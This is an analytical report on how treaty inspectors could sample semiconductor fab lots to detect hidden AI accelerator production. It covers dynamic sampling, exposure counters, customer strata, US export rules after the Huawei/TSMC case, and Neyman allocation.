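Fabs already face a version of the coverage problem, because they can't practically check every lot after every step, and a machine that starts shedding particles can spoil thousands of wafers before anyone notices. Engineers track the wafers at risk, which *Dispatching of Lots to Dynamically Reduce the Wafers at Risk* defines as the number of wafers processed on a tool between two defect inspections.

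Marking every second lot for inspection when it enters the fab can leave some machines unchecked. Nduhura Munga, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2012), in *Industrial Implementation of a Dynamic Sampling Algorithm in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, show how lots 2, 4 and 6 may all happen to go to one machine while the unmarked lots go to another. Engineers then check the first machine too often and never check the second.

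An alternative at an STMicroelectronics fab in Crolles, France, which has more than 200 products, chooses which lots to inspect only after they reach the inspection station. A program looks up which machines each lot has been through. For each machine, it compares the number of wafers that would remain unchecked with that machine's limit, then combines the results into a score. When a new lot arrives, the program tests whether swapping it for a waiting lot would lower the score, and keeps the set with the lower score. One inspection can clear several machines. In a simulation on three months of past data, the fab measured 10% fewer lots, yet the maximum number of wafers at risk on each machine, averaged across machines, fell by 61%. In the first stage of actual use, the fab found that it could skip more than 30% of checks without adding to the risk.

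This scheme would be much worse at catching a cheating operator than a faulty tool, because it relies on a fault affecting one lot after another. If a scanner has been scratching every wafer since Monday, any lot it printed on Wednesday will reveal the problem, and a clean lot is good evidence that earlier ones are clean too. Mislabelling one lot does not affect the next. If ten of the 1,000 lots that went through a scanner hold accelerators, opening one random lot gives a 1% chance of finding one, and finding a correctly labelled lot is almost no evidence about the other 999.

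The score is also predictable. An operator who knows the formula can run a hidden lot just behind one that the program has selected, when another check on the same machines would add little. The lots that are skipped because they seem redundant are the safest ones to falsify, although skipping them makes sense when faults are accidental. *Dispatching of Lots to Dynamically Reduce the Wafers at Risk* goes further by guiding staff to process lots that let later inspections cover more machines. In a treaty inspection, the operator would learn from that guidance in advance which lots not to falsify.

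Inspectors could not rely on the fab's own defect checks alone either. *Computation of Wafer-At-Risk from Theory to Real Life Demonstration* explains that fabs with many products cannot write a measurement program for each one, so most mark wafer lots of their high-volume products for measurement. An accelerator made in small numbers under a false name could therefore go unchecked.

Inspectors could keep the counters and change how they choose lots. Every lot would have some minimum chance of selection, and the chance would be higher for lots that had passed through a machine that had gone a long time without an inspected lot. Inspectors would draw the lots themselves, after the lots had passed the agreed counting point, so that the operator could not predict the selection.

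### SMIC's wafer bridge and the edge of a tool group

Minimum coverage assumes that inspectors know which machines a lot could have reached, and those machines may not all be in one building. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported that a bridge with an automated overhead track can carry wafers between two SMIC buildings. One building made advanced logic and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to it. The other officially ran only older processes and could import many of the same tools. Patel and colleagues argued that the two were effectively one fab for production, though regulators treated them separately.

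In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, McCaul (2024), writing as chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS might refuse a machine to the advanced building and license the same machine for its neighbour. He relied on Patel and colleagues for the bridge, so his letter doesn't independently confirm it. Neither account shows that a particular wafer or tool crossed between the buildings, but the gap in the rules existed whether or not one did.

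BIS changed its guidance a month later. Suppliers must now treat two buildings as a single facility if a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins them and a company makes advanced chips in one of them, unless BIS has issued an opinion that resolves the matter. The new guidance covers the bridge but not every way of sharing tools. Patel and colleagues also described a Chinese company building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted fab, and pointed out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them elsewhere.

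The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would draw a wider boundary. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, it would shift controls from individual plants towards companies and their affiliates, so that five Chinese firms could not buy equipment for older facilities and move it to advanced ones. In early December 2026, *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) described Washington as still pursuing the bill, which was not yet law.

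A company-wide boundary may suit export control, where the worry is that a tool will move once and stay, but inspectors who sample lots need to know where wafers can go during production. Suppose the leading-edge and older lines in the earlier example, where inspectors opened 60 and 40 lots, were in neighbouring buildings. The operator could cut the chance of detection from 97% to 40% by sending the ten accelerator lots across a bridge for their last few steps and listing them among the older building's 800 lots.

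Inspectors could avoid this by putting both buildings' lots on one list and sorting each lot by the most advanced scanner used on it, wherever it finished. A tool group would include every interchangeable machine that a wafer can reach partway through its route, whether by track, cart or truck. The operator would have to declare each transfer, and inspectors would need a counter on the bridge.

### Counting exposures to check the size of a stratum

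Inspectors cannot find an undeclared lot by sampling from the declared list. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker suggested that they could detect under-reported production by installing instruments on chip-making machines or their power supplies, monitoring the fab's purchases for undeclared materials, or continuously watching the exits for undeclared chip shipments. To find undeclared machines inside a declared fab, he also suggested inspecting the building and its layout and checking incoming machines and components.

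Baker offered this as a hypothetical system rather than a policy recommendation. His estimate of inspection costs assumes that inspectors can verify output without stopping production, for example by monitoring the machines' inputs and outputs. He warned that costs could otherwise be much higher.

A counter on a scanner fits that assumption, since it need not interrupt the work. Count one exposure each time a wafer goes through a scanner for a layer. For any scanner group, the total should be:

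exposures = sum over all strata of (wafers in the stratum × visits per wafer to the group)

In an invented example, a fab declares 200 lots on a newer flow and 80 on an older one, with 25 wafers in each lot. Each wafer passes through EUV scanners ten times and immersion scanners 30 times on the newer flow, and through immersion scanners 40 times on the older flow, which doesn't use EUV. The table shows what the counters would read if the operator declared everything honestly, and under each of three ways of cheating with ten lots.

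| What the operator does | EUV exposures | Immersion exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Declares everything honestly | 50,000 | 230,000 |
| Runs ten extra lots on the newer flow and leaves them off the list | 52,500 | 237,500 |
| Lists ten newer-flow lots among the 80 older-flow lots | 52,500 | 227,500 |
| Lists ten accelerator lots as phone processors on the same flow | 50,000 | 230,000 |

Inspectors can use the EUV count to detect both unlisted lots and lots in the wrong flow stratum, and the immersion count to tell which has happened. With more flows, they would need counts from more scanner groups, and the flows would have to use those groups in different proportions.

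Real counts would not match this neatly, because a fab can strip off the resist and expose a wafer again when a pattern prints badly. SMT2020 includes such rework at about a third of its lithography steps, for between 0.5% and 2% of lots. In the invented fab, 2% rework at every EUV layer would add 1,000 exposures, the same number as four unlisted lots would. Inspectors could tell rework from unlisted lots by counting exposures at each layer, because rework repeats one layer while an unlisted lot adds 25 exposures at each of the ten.

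Engineering lots also use scanner time, and research cited by Hassoun and colleagues found that they can make up to a third of the lots in progress. If the declaration leaves them out, the exposure counts will be far too high even if the fab has hidden nothing. Inspectors also have to count wafers rather than lots, since some lots are not full. Because a lot can take 75 days to finish, they should compare one layer's exposures with the wafers that passed that layer in the same period, not with the wafers that the fab started or shipped.

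Inspectors most need to find the violation in the bottom row of the table, but its counter readings are the same as an honest fab's. Accelerators might need a few more wiring layers than phone processors, but two extra immersion layers on ten lots would add only 500 exposures out of 230,000, well within the number that ordinary rework adds. Counting exposures separately for each mask could distinguish the two products, because they use different masks. Inspectors would still need to check which chip design each mask carries.

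## Customers as strata

Inspectors cannot use scanner counts to tell accelerators from phone processors made on the same process flow, but the two usually go to different companies. Unlike a product label or process flow, a customer's name identifies an outsider who can contradict the fab. If a phone maker ordered 140 lots and the operator turned ten of them into accelerators for someone else, the phone maker would be ten lots short and would probably ask why.

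Naming one customer per lot is often not enough. One company may design a chip, a second may order it on the designer's behalf, and the fab may ship the wafers to a third for packaging. Inspectors would want the operator to declare all three, because the designer knows what the chip does, the buyer knows how many wafers it paid for, and the packager can count the wafers that arrive.

The operator could avoid a complaint by running ten extra lots under the phone maker's name. The phone maker would then receive its 140 lots, but the fab's list would contain 150. Inspectors could find the difference by asking the phone maker how many lots it received, much as financial auditors write to a company's customers to confirm what they owe. One letter covers every lot under that name, so this check works even if the inspectors open few lots. The operator might claim that the fab scrapped the ten extra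 lots, which is another reason to require the fab to keep scrapped wafers.

### A deceived fab and a colluding fab

A confirmation letter is useful only if the customer is honest, and sometimes the customer is cheating. It might order an accelerator and describe it to the fab as a networking chip. The fab's records would repeat the false description, although nobody at the fab had lied. The fab's engineers could then help inspectors a great deal, because they know the die size and the process options the customer chose and have no reason to protect the customer.

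A customer may deceive the fab, or the two may collude. The lots are mislabelled in either case, and an inspector who opened one would see the same circuits. Background checks on customers work fairly well against a customer who deceives the fab, but they are much weaker against collusion, because the fab supplies most of the information. A colluding customer will also confirm whatever deliveries the fab declares, and the purchase orders, invoices and shipping records will all agree.

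Export controls on chips are mostly designed for cases where customers deceive an honest fab. Treaty inspectors would also have to plan for collusion between the fab and its customers, especially if the fab's own government wanted the accelerators.

### How Huawei got accelerator dies from TSMC

The best-known case involves Huawei, a Chinese technology company. US export rules prevent TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. A second CSIS article, *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, attributes the diversion to shell companies and intermediary design firms.

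The case became public in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die in one of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The evidence came from a finished product, long after the wafers had left the fab.

The US government responded mainly by tightening its rules. In January 2025, the export control bureau BIS gave fabs new duties to check their customers. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced these duties and a second rule that added 14 entities in China and two in Singapore to the Entity List. It is unclear whether TSMC has paid any penalty. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a House member has since urged the government to enforce the new duties.

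A stratum for companies on restricted lists would have missed these orders because Huawei did not place them. Sorting by nationality would have been unreliable too. CSIS points out that a middleman could be a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List or a non-Chinese company abroad.

A stratum for customers with no known product would have had a better chance, because 2 million accelerator dies have to go into some product. So would a stratum for orders that looked too large for the customer's business. However, an intermediary design firm with real products and a plausible sales forecast could have avoided both.

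Inspectors who opened lots at random might have done well without customer strata. If each wafer yielded 60 usable dies, 2 million dies would have taken about 33,000 wafers, or 1,300 full lots. If those lots were among 50,000 on the same process flow, inspectors who opened 115 at random would have had about a 95% chance of opening at least one of the 1,300.

Inspectors would also have had to find something wrong with the lot they opened. They could have done so if the middleman had described the chip as something other than an accelerator, because the circuits would not have matched the label. But if the middleman had ordered accelerators and lied only about who would receive them, every lot would have matched its declaration. Catching that lie requires tracking the chips after they leave the fab.

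### The US Foundry Due Diligence Rule

In January 2025, BIS introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, formally titled *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Its duties amount to a working legal scheme for sorting chips by a combination of customer, process, product and packager.

Under earlier guidance, fabs were supposed to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS concluded that smaller chips could also exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

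The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by requiring fabs and packaging companies to presume that a logic chip they export is a controlled data-centre chip if it is made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or has non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. The control covers chips with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the chip also has a performance density of 5.92 or more. Total processing performance is roughly the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

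A fab can overcome the presumption if a sufficiently trusted company vouches for the chip. The table lists the options in the January 2025 text.

| Who vouches for the chip | What the company must state |
|---|---|
| A designer that is "approved" or "authorised" | The chip's performance is below the limits |
| The fab, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The package has fewer than 30 billion transistors; or it has no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion (exports completed in 2027) or 40 billion (2029 onwards) |
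| An approved packaging company | The same as for the fab |

The text gives no higher limit for 2028. The original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Apple, Nvidia and Boeing, and the list of approved packagers had 24. A designer not on the list could still qualify as authorised if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a set of mostly allied countries, had no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and gave the fab information to pass on to BIS.

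The rule also includes a simple way to estimate the number of transistors. The fab multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors the process node can fit into a square millimetre. The estimate may be well above the true number, but a chip whose estimate is under the limit is safely under it. In borderline cases, the fab can count the transistors in the design file instead.

On a hypothetical process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to 300 mm² of silicon. A 110 mm² phone processor would have 11 billion, well under the limit. Two 200 mm² dies would each be under it too, at 20 billion, but a package containing both would exceed it because the rule counts the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in a package. The packager's identity therefore matters even to an inspector who only visits the fab.

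BIS preferred the node and the transistor count because a fab can verify the node immediately and check the count with the packager. It warned that performance may be hard to assess even from a design file. Treaty inspectors could copy the presumption for similar reasons, placing every lot on an advanced flow in a stratum for possible accelerators and moving it only if someone produced good evidence that it belonged elsewhere.

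The designer exception would be a poor model for customer strata. Under the exception, an approved designer's statement about a chip's performance is enough, even if the chip has far more than 30 billion transistors. This makes sense if the danger is an unknown company deceiving an honest fab, and it saves the fab a lot of paperwork. In a treaty, however, a colluding designer could move its lots out of the high-risk stratum by submitting a false datasheet.

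### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The rule is still in force, with amendments. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the end date of the easier route for designers from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer not on the approved list can count as authorised only for 180 days after applying to join it.

A larger change took effect on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places that need a US licence for advanced AI chips. According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are based. *美, 동남아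 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the route through approved packagers is now much narrower, and that the aim is to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through paper companies in third countries.

The November rule also repealed a worldwide licence requirement from the Biden administration. A fab that cannot overcome the presumption therefore needs a licence only for certain destinations, customers and uses. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

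Sorting by node alone brings in many ordinary products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, describes the November rule as a threat to chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. A treaty inspector could treat all such chips as possible accelerators without stopping shipments, but would then have many more lots to choose from and need a way to decide which to open first.

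### Which customers should worry inspectors?

Inspectors might look first at new customers. A front company set up to buy accelerators under a false description is likely to have a short history, and a fab probably has few new customers on its advanced flows, so opening at least one lot from each would take little work. But honest start-ups are also new, and a patient operator could register a front company years ahead and have it order a few harmless chips.

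The lack of a public product is better evidence because inspectors can follow it up. If a customer says that its chip goes into a router, inspectors can buy the router, remove the chip and compare it with the wafer. Companies that design chips for their own data centres have nothing on sale to compare, and neither do companies whose products haven't launched yet. Inspectors could ask to see the chip in use, or come back after the launch.

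State ownership is a cruder marker. A government that wanted hidden accelerators could more easily instruct a company it owned, but it can also put pressure on private companies. State-owned companies also buy chips for phone networks and bank cards. Countries with many state-owned firms would probably object to a rule that singled them out, and inspectors would gain little from the dispute.

Lots made for a customer that shares an owner with the fab deserve more attention, because there is no outside customer who might complain. If one parent company controls both, the customer's letter confirming deliveries is little better than the fab's own word. However, companies such as Intel and Samsung make chips of their own design in their own fabs. If most of a fab's output is for its owner, shared ownership applies to nearly every lot, and inspectors cannot use it to choose which ones to open.

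Inspectors can measure die size themselves, and a die that is unusually large for its declared use is a clue that the declaration may be false. A 600 mm² die declared as a phone processor would need an explanation, so a careful cheater would declare it as a server or networking chip instead.

BIS has turned many such clues into a form that fabs must complete for authorised designers. The fab must state whether the company lacks a website, has placed an order out of proportion to its size, shares senior staff with a restricted company, or is paying more than the market price. The fab has to investigate any "yes" before going ahead. This could expose a carelessly set up front company, but a colluding fab would answer falsely.

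A strong objection to concentrating on suspicious customers is that an established customer offers better cover. It orders many lots, so ten more are less conspicuous, and nobody is surprised when it tapes out a large new chip. Suppose a flow has 200 lots that the operator declares as something other than accelerators, 20 from new customers and 180 from established ones. Ten of the 200 hold accelerators, and inspectors can open 40. If they open all 20 lots from new customers and 20 of the others, they are certain to find at least one of the ten if all ten are from new customers, but have only a 70% chance if all ten are from established ones. Drawing all 40 at random would give them about a 90% chance in either case.

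An established customer is good cover only if it takes part in the scheme or inspectors cannot contact it. A large phone maker has its own purchasing records and sells products that anyone can buy and take apart. If it took part, many of its employees would have to keep quiet. If an operator used its name without its knowledge, a single letter from inspectors to the company could expose the scheme. A front company has no such records or independent staff, but it has few lots, so inspectors can easily sample them thoroughly. Inspectors should therefore open extra lots from customers with risk markers, with the number depending on how valuable hidden production in those lots would be, but should never exempt other customers from sampling.

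### Keeping customers' names secret

Foundries make chips for competing companies, and a list of lots by customer would reveal a company's sales plans months before its products appeared. A foundry that leaked such a list could lose business. BIS notes that some contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse confidential material such as a customer's design file, even for its own compliance checks. An inspection agreement would have to override these clauses or require customers to waive them.

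Inspectors don't always need customers' names. The fab could give each customer a fixed code, or it could put customers into groups, such as phone companies or new customers, and disclose only the group.

| What the fab discloses | Can inspectors open a lot from every customer? | Can they research its products and owners? | Can they confirm deliveries with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
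| A fixed code for each customer | Yes, if the codes are honest | No | Only through someone who knows the names |
| Groups of customers | No | No | No |

Inspectors can be much more likely to find an accelerator lot if they know each lot's customer code than if they know only its customer group. Suppose ten customers have ten lots each, and one of them is a front company whose ten lots all hold accelerators. Inspectors can open ten lots. If they know only that all 100 lots belong to the same group, they have to draw at random, and they have a 67% chance of finding an accelerator lot. If each lot carries a customer code, they can open one lot per code and are certain to find one, without learning any company's name. If the operator has instead hidden one accelerator lot under each code, opening one lot per code gives a 65% chance, slightly lower than a random draw.

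Customer codes are useful only if the fab assigns them honestly. In the same example, the operator could list the front company's ten lots under the code of a customer with 200 genuine lots, and a plan that took one lot from each code would have less than a 5% chance of selecting any of them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by having the fab deposit a list of codes and names with an independent key holder before production starts. The key holder could ask each customer how many wafers it received and tell inspectors only whether the answer matched the total for that code.

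Codes also hide small customers better than large ones. Anyone who follows the industry could guess which company is behind a code with a quarter of a fab's 3 nm lots, but a front company would most likely be small and so stay anonymous. Inspectors could ask the key holder for the names behind the lots they select, and then look up those companies' products and owners. They still could not research customers before selecting their lots, when a risk marker would be most useful.

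## Neyman allocation: the best division for estimating a total

Once inspectors have sorted a fab's lots into strata, they have to decide how many to open in each. The simplest rule is proportional allocation, in which they open the same fraction of every stratum. Neyman allocation is the standard improvement, in which they open more lots in strata that are large or whose lots vary widely. For a given number of inspections, it gives the most precise estimate of a total, such as the number of working accelerator dies a fab has made. But inspectors who use it carelessly to look for hidden accelerators may never open a lot in the strata where an operator would hide them.

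### A survey of Polish workers

Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician, worked out the rule while helping a Warsaw institute survey Poland's working class. The 1931 census records were kept in 123,383 bundles, one for each small district, and the institute could study only some of them. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) pointed out that it would be unreasonable to take the same percentage of districts from an area where 60% of people were workers as from one where 5% were. Arthur Bowley, a British statistician whose theory he was extending, had considered only samples proportional to the size of each stratum. Neyman asked how to divide a fixed number of samples among the strata to give the final estimate the smallest possible variance, which is the average squared error over many repeated samples.

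The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the same rule in 1923, and *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* (Kadane, 2005) cites historical research that traces the idea to an 1883 paper by Gram. Neyman's 1934 paper did not credit Tschuprow, which *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1995) calls "merely an oversight" on a kind interpretation. Leon Isserlis had publicly accused Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's earlier work on sampling, but Fienberg and Tanur note that he missed the new omission when he commented on the 1934 paper. They think Neyman's version had more influence because Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far from any real survey, while Neyman gave survey-takers a procedure they could follow. Some statisticians now name the rule after both Tschuprow and Neyman.

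### Where one more inspection helps most

Suppose inspectors measure something in every lot they open, such as the number of working dies. Stratum h has Nₕ lots, and the inspectors open nₕ of them. Let Sₕ be the standard deviation among the stratum's lots, a measure of how far a typical lot lies from the stratum's average. To estimate the fab's total, the inspectors multiply the average of the opened lots in each stratum by Nₕ and add up the results. If they choose the lots at random within each stratum, then:

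variance of the estimated total = Σ Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ − Σ NₕSₕ²

The second sum is the finite-population correction, which accounts for inspectors having no uncertainty about the lots they have opened. It does not depend on how they divide their inspections, so they only need to minimize the first sum.

Each extra inspection in a stratum reduces the first sum by about Nₕ²Sₕ²/nₕ², so the benefit shrinks as nₕ grows. If one more inspection would help more in stratum A than in stratum B, the inspectors should move one from B to A. They have found the best division when no such move helps, which happens when NₕSₕ/nₕ is the same in every stratum. With n inspections in total, that gives:

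nₕ = n × NₕSₕ / (sum of NₕSₕ over all strata)

The sampling fraction nₕ/Nₕ is therefore proportional to Sₕ alone. A stratum whose lots have three times the standard deviation of another's gets three times the sampling fraction, whatever its size.

Some lots take longer to examine than others. If each inspection in stratum h takes cₕ hours, inspectors should instead equalize the benefit per hour, Nₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ²cₕ), across strata. The best division then has nₕ proportional to NₕSₕ/√cₕ. Because of the square root, making a stratum's lots take four times as long to examine only halves its inspections relative to the others.

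### Estimating how many accelerators work

Suppose a fab declares 4,000 lots of accelerators in a year, 1,000 on a mature process flow and 3,000 on a newer one. Inspectors can test 200 lots and want to know the average yield, the percentage of dies that work. Lot yields have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on the mature flow and 6 on the newer one.

The products NₕSₕ are 2,000 and 18,000, so the inspectors should test 20 mature lots and 180 newer ones. Without the finite-population correction, the variance of the estimated average yield is (1/4)² × 2²/20 + (3/4)² × 6²/180 = 0.0125 + 0.1125 = 0.125. The table compares this allocation with other ways to divide the 200 inspections.

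| Division | Mature lots tested | Newer lots tested | Variance of the average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 20 | 180 | 0.125 |
| Halfway between Neyman and proportional | 35 | 165 | 0.130 |
| Proportional | 50 | 150 | 0.140 |
| Equal numbers | 100 | 100 | 0.205 |

Proportional allocation would need 224 inspections to match the precision that Neyman allocation gives with 200, a modest saving for strata whose standard deviations differ by a factor of three. The saving depends only on how much the standard deviations differ from their average. Weighted by the number of lots, that average is 5, so the standard deviations of 2 and 6 differ from it by 3 and 1. The weighted average of the squared differences is 3, and dividing by 200 inspections gives 0.015, the gap between 0.140 and 0.125. If all the strata had the same standard deviation, Neyman and proportional allocation would be identical.

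An agreement that limits or tracks AI chips would depend on an accurate count of working dies, which Neyman allocation is well suited to estimating. An operator could declare every accelerator lot honestly but understate the yield and keep the surplus. If each lot has 1,500 dies, the fab in the example makes 6 million, and the standard error of the estimated number of working dies is about 21,000. Understating the yield by one percentage point would hide 60,000 dies, nearly three standard errors. If the fab reports a yield for each lot, inspectors can get a more precise estimate by retesting lots and estimating the average difference between the retested and reported yields. They would then use the standard deviation of those differences in the formula.

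For a count like this, inspectors might also test one wafer from each lot instead of all 25. Neyman advised survey-takers to draw many small units rather than a few large ones, because people in the same district tend to resemble each other. Wafers in the same lot go through the same machines at about the same time, so their yields are probably similar too. With time to test 200 wafers, inspectors would probably learn more from one wafer in each of 200 lots than from every wafer in eight lots.

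Differences in testing time could change the division. If a mature lot took one hour to test and a newer lot took four, inspectors with 380 hours should test 20 mature lots and 90 newer ones. The newer flow would then get 4.5 times as many inspections as the mature flow, instead of nine times as many.

### Small strata, whole numbers and visits that end early

The formula can assign a stratum more inspections than it has lots. Suppose the fab has also run ten pilot lots of a new process, whose yields vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that inspectors can test 1,000 lots. The formula would assign about 15 inspections to the ten pilot lots. The remedy is to test all ten and divide the other 990 inspections between the two large strata by the same formula, which gives 99 and 891.

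Inspectors may have to repeat this, because the inspections left over from one stratum can push another over its limit. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak, 2021) gives an example with 20 strata of 1,000 items each and a total sample of 8,000. On the first pass, the formula assigned about 2,900 items to one stratum and 1,900 to another. Capping both at 1,000 pushed a third stratum over its limit, and capping that one pushed a fourth over by a single item. Survey statisticians had long used this procedure, known as recursive Neyman allocation, without a proof that it gave the best possible result, and the paper provides one.

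Inspectors also need whole numbers, but the formula usually gives fractions. *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators with multiple parameters* (2025) notes that the rounded numbers may not add up to the planned total, and describes Wright's exact method, which avoids this problem. For large samples, simple rounding is good enough. Wesołowski and colleagues found that careful rounding gave practically the same variance as the best whole-number division. Rounding matters more when the strata are small, as they would be if inspectors divided a flow by customer or by scanner.

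Kadane's step-by-step method produces whole numbers from the start. Inspectors begin with one lot from each stratum, then add each further inspection where it would reduce variance most for its cost. In the yield example with equal costs, they would test one lot from each flow, then 12 more from the newer flow before returning to the mature one. After 200 inspections, they would have tested 20 lots from the mature flow and 180 from the newer one, as the formula gives.

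With the step-by-step list, inspectors don't have to know in advance how many lots they will get through. Kadane's problem came from an audit of a government database. The auditors could guess how the strata compared in cost, but thought their estimate of the overall cost might be off by a factor of two, or even five. Under an ordinary plan they might have run out of money partway through and left some strata short, but the list let them stop at any point and still have the best division for what they had spent. Fab inspectors would have a similar problem on early visits, since nobody has much experience of how long it takes to identify the circuits in an unfamiliar lot.

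Kadane requires that the decision to stop not depend on what the sample shows or on what the next items are likely to show. Auditors can meet this condition more easily than treaty inspectors. In a fab, the operator controls the building and could find a reason to end a visit just before the inspectors reached a lot it didn't want them to examine. Inspectors could guard against this by keeping the list of sampled lots secret and taking custody of all of them at the start.

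### How wrong can the division be?

Small departures from the best division raise the variance only slightly. In the yield example, testing 30 mature lots and 170 newer ones instead of 20 and 180 raises it by 2%. The halfway compromise in the table raises it by 4%, compared with 12% for proportional allocation. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* studies such compromises in business surveys and proves that there is always a flat region near the optimum, though the halfway point is not always the best choice within it. Inspectors could therefore shift a few inspections for other reasons, such as covering a rarely used scanner, and lose almost no precision.

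Large mistakes about the standard deviations, however, can make Neyman allocation worse than proportional allocation. Suppose the inspectors swapped the two standard deviations and believed that the mature flow had the standard deviation of 6. Both products NₕSₕ would then be 6,000, and the inspectors would test 100 lots from each flow. The variance would be 0.205, which is 46% higher than under proportional allocation, which ignores the standard deviations.

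Neyman gave the same warning and recommended proportional allocation where researchers cannot judge the standard deviations beforehand. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on human checks of AI systems, gives a mathematical reason. Proportional allocation minimises an upper limit on the error that holds however the values are distributed within each stratum. The extra precision of Neyman allocation depends on the standard deviations, which someone first has to estimate.

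### A stratum with no declared accelerators

For yields, inspectors could estimate the standard deviations from the fab's past test results or from a small pilot sample. If they are looking for hidden accelerators instead, they need the standard deviation of the number of accelerators per lot, and the easiest source for that is the fab's declaration. In a stratum of 700 lots declared as phone processors, every lot has a declared count of zero accelerators, so the standard deviation is also zero and the formula allocates no inspections to the stratum. An operator who knew this could hide accelerators in those lots with no risk of detection.

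Skipping the stratum doesn't harm the estimate if the labels are true, but the inspection is meant to test the labels, so inspectors can't assume they're true when planning it.

A pilot sample does not solve the problem. Statisticians often have to learn the standard deviations from the same samples they use for the estimate, so *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats allocation as a series of decisions. But suppose ten of the 700 phone lots hold accelerators and inspectors open 20 as a pilot. They have about a 75% chance of finding only phone processors. The measured standard deviation would then also be zero, so the formula would assign the remaining inspections to other strata. If the pilot did include an accelerator lot, the inspectors would already have proved the violation and would have little need for the formula.

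Another possible fix is to set a minimum number of inspections for each stratum. *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives a typical minimum of one. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) extends the recursive method to handle any set of minimums and maximums. One inspection among the 700 phone lots would have a 1.4% chance of hitting one of the ten that hold accelerators, so inspectors would want a much higher minimum. The algorithm can allocate inspections to the other strata given whatever minimum they choose, but they have to choose it some other way.

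Neyman was reluctant to drop a stratum that seemed to have little in it, even though nobody in his survey was hiding workers. He noted that an area where only 5% of people were workers might be so large that it had as many workers as the area with 60%, and that workers' families in the two areas might live quite differently. Similarly, each lot from an older process flow may offer little AI computing power, but a fab can have a great many such lots.

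### Using the spread that cheating would create

Inspectors can plan for the standard deviation that would result if the operator were cheating, instead of using the declared one.

Let vₕ be the value per lot in stratum h, which inspectors would have to estimate from how good an accelerator each process flow can produce. Suppose a share p of the stratum's lots is mislabelled. A mislabelled lot then has the value vₕ, and an honest one has the value zero. The average value is p·vₕ, and the average of the squared values is p·vₕ². The variance is the second figure minus the square of the first, or vₕ²·p(1 − p), and so:

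Sₕ = vₕ√(p(1 − p))

If p is the same in every stratum, the square root cancels out of the allocation formula. Then nₕ is proportional to Nₕvₕ, and the sampling fraction is proportional to vₕ. Inspectors need to know that p doesn't vary between strata, but they don't need to know its value.

The fab in the earlier example has 200 leading-edge lots and 800 older ones, none declared as accelerators. If a leading-edge lot has a value of 1 and an older lot 0.25, Nₕvₕ is 200 for both strata. Inspectors with 100 inspections should therefore open 50 lots from each, which is 25% of the leading-edge lots and about 6% of the older ones. A formula based on the declared contents would have given neither stratum any inspections.

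A product label can no longer exempt a lot from inspection, because vₕ depends on what the process flow could have made, not on what the operator says it made. Inspectors would still skip a stratum with vₕ = 0, so they would need strong technical evidence before assigning zero to any flow that produces working logic chips.

### An operator who chooses where to cheat

The weak point is the assumption that p is the same in every stratum. Unlike the standard deviation of yields, p can change in response to the inspection plan, because a cheating operator chooses how many lots to mislabel in each stratum and may do so after learning how the inspectors divide their visits.

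If inspectors expect p to vary between strata, they will divide their visits differently. For small p, the standard deviation is roughly vₕ√p, so a stratum with four times the expected share of mislabelled lots gets about twice the weight. In the example, inspectors who expected the operator to mislabel 1% of the leading-edge lots and 4% of the older ones would open 34 leading-edge lots and 66 older ones instead of 50 of each. An operator who found out about this guess would have a reason to cheat on the leading-edge line instead. A better forecast would not help for long, since the operator could react to that too.

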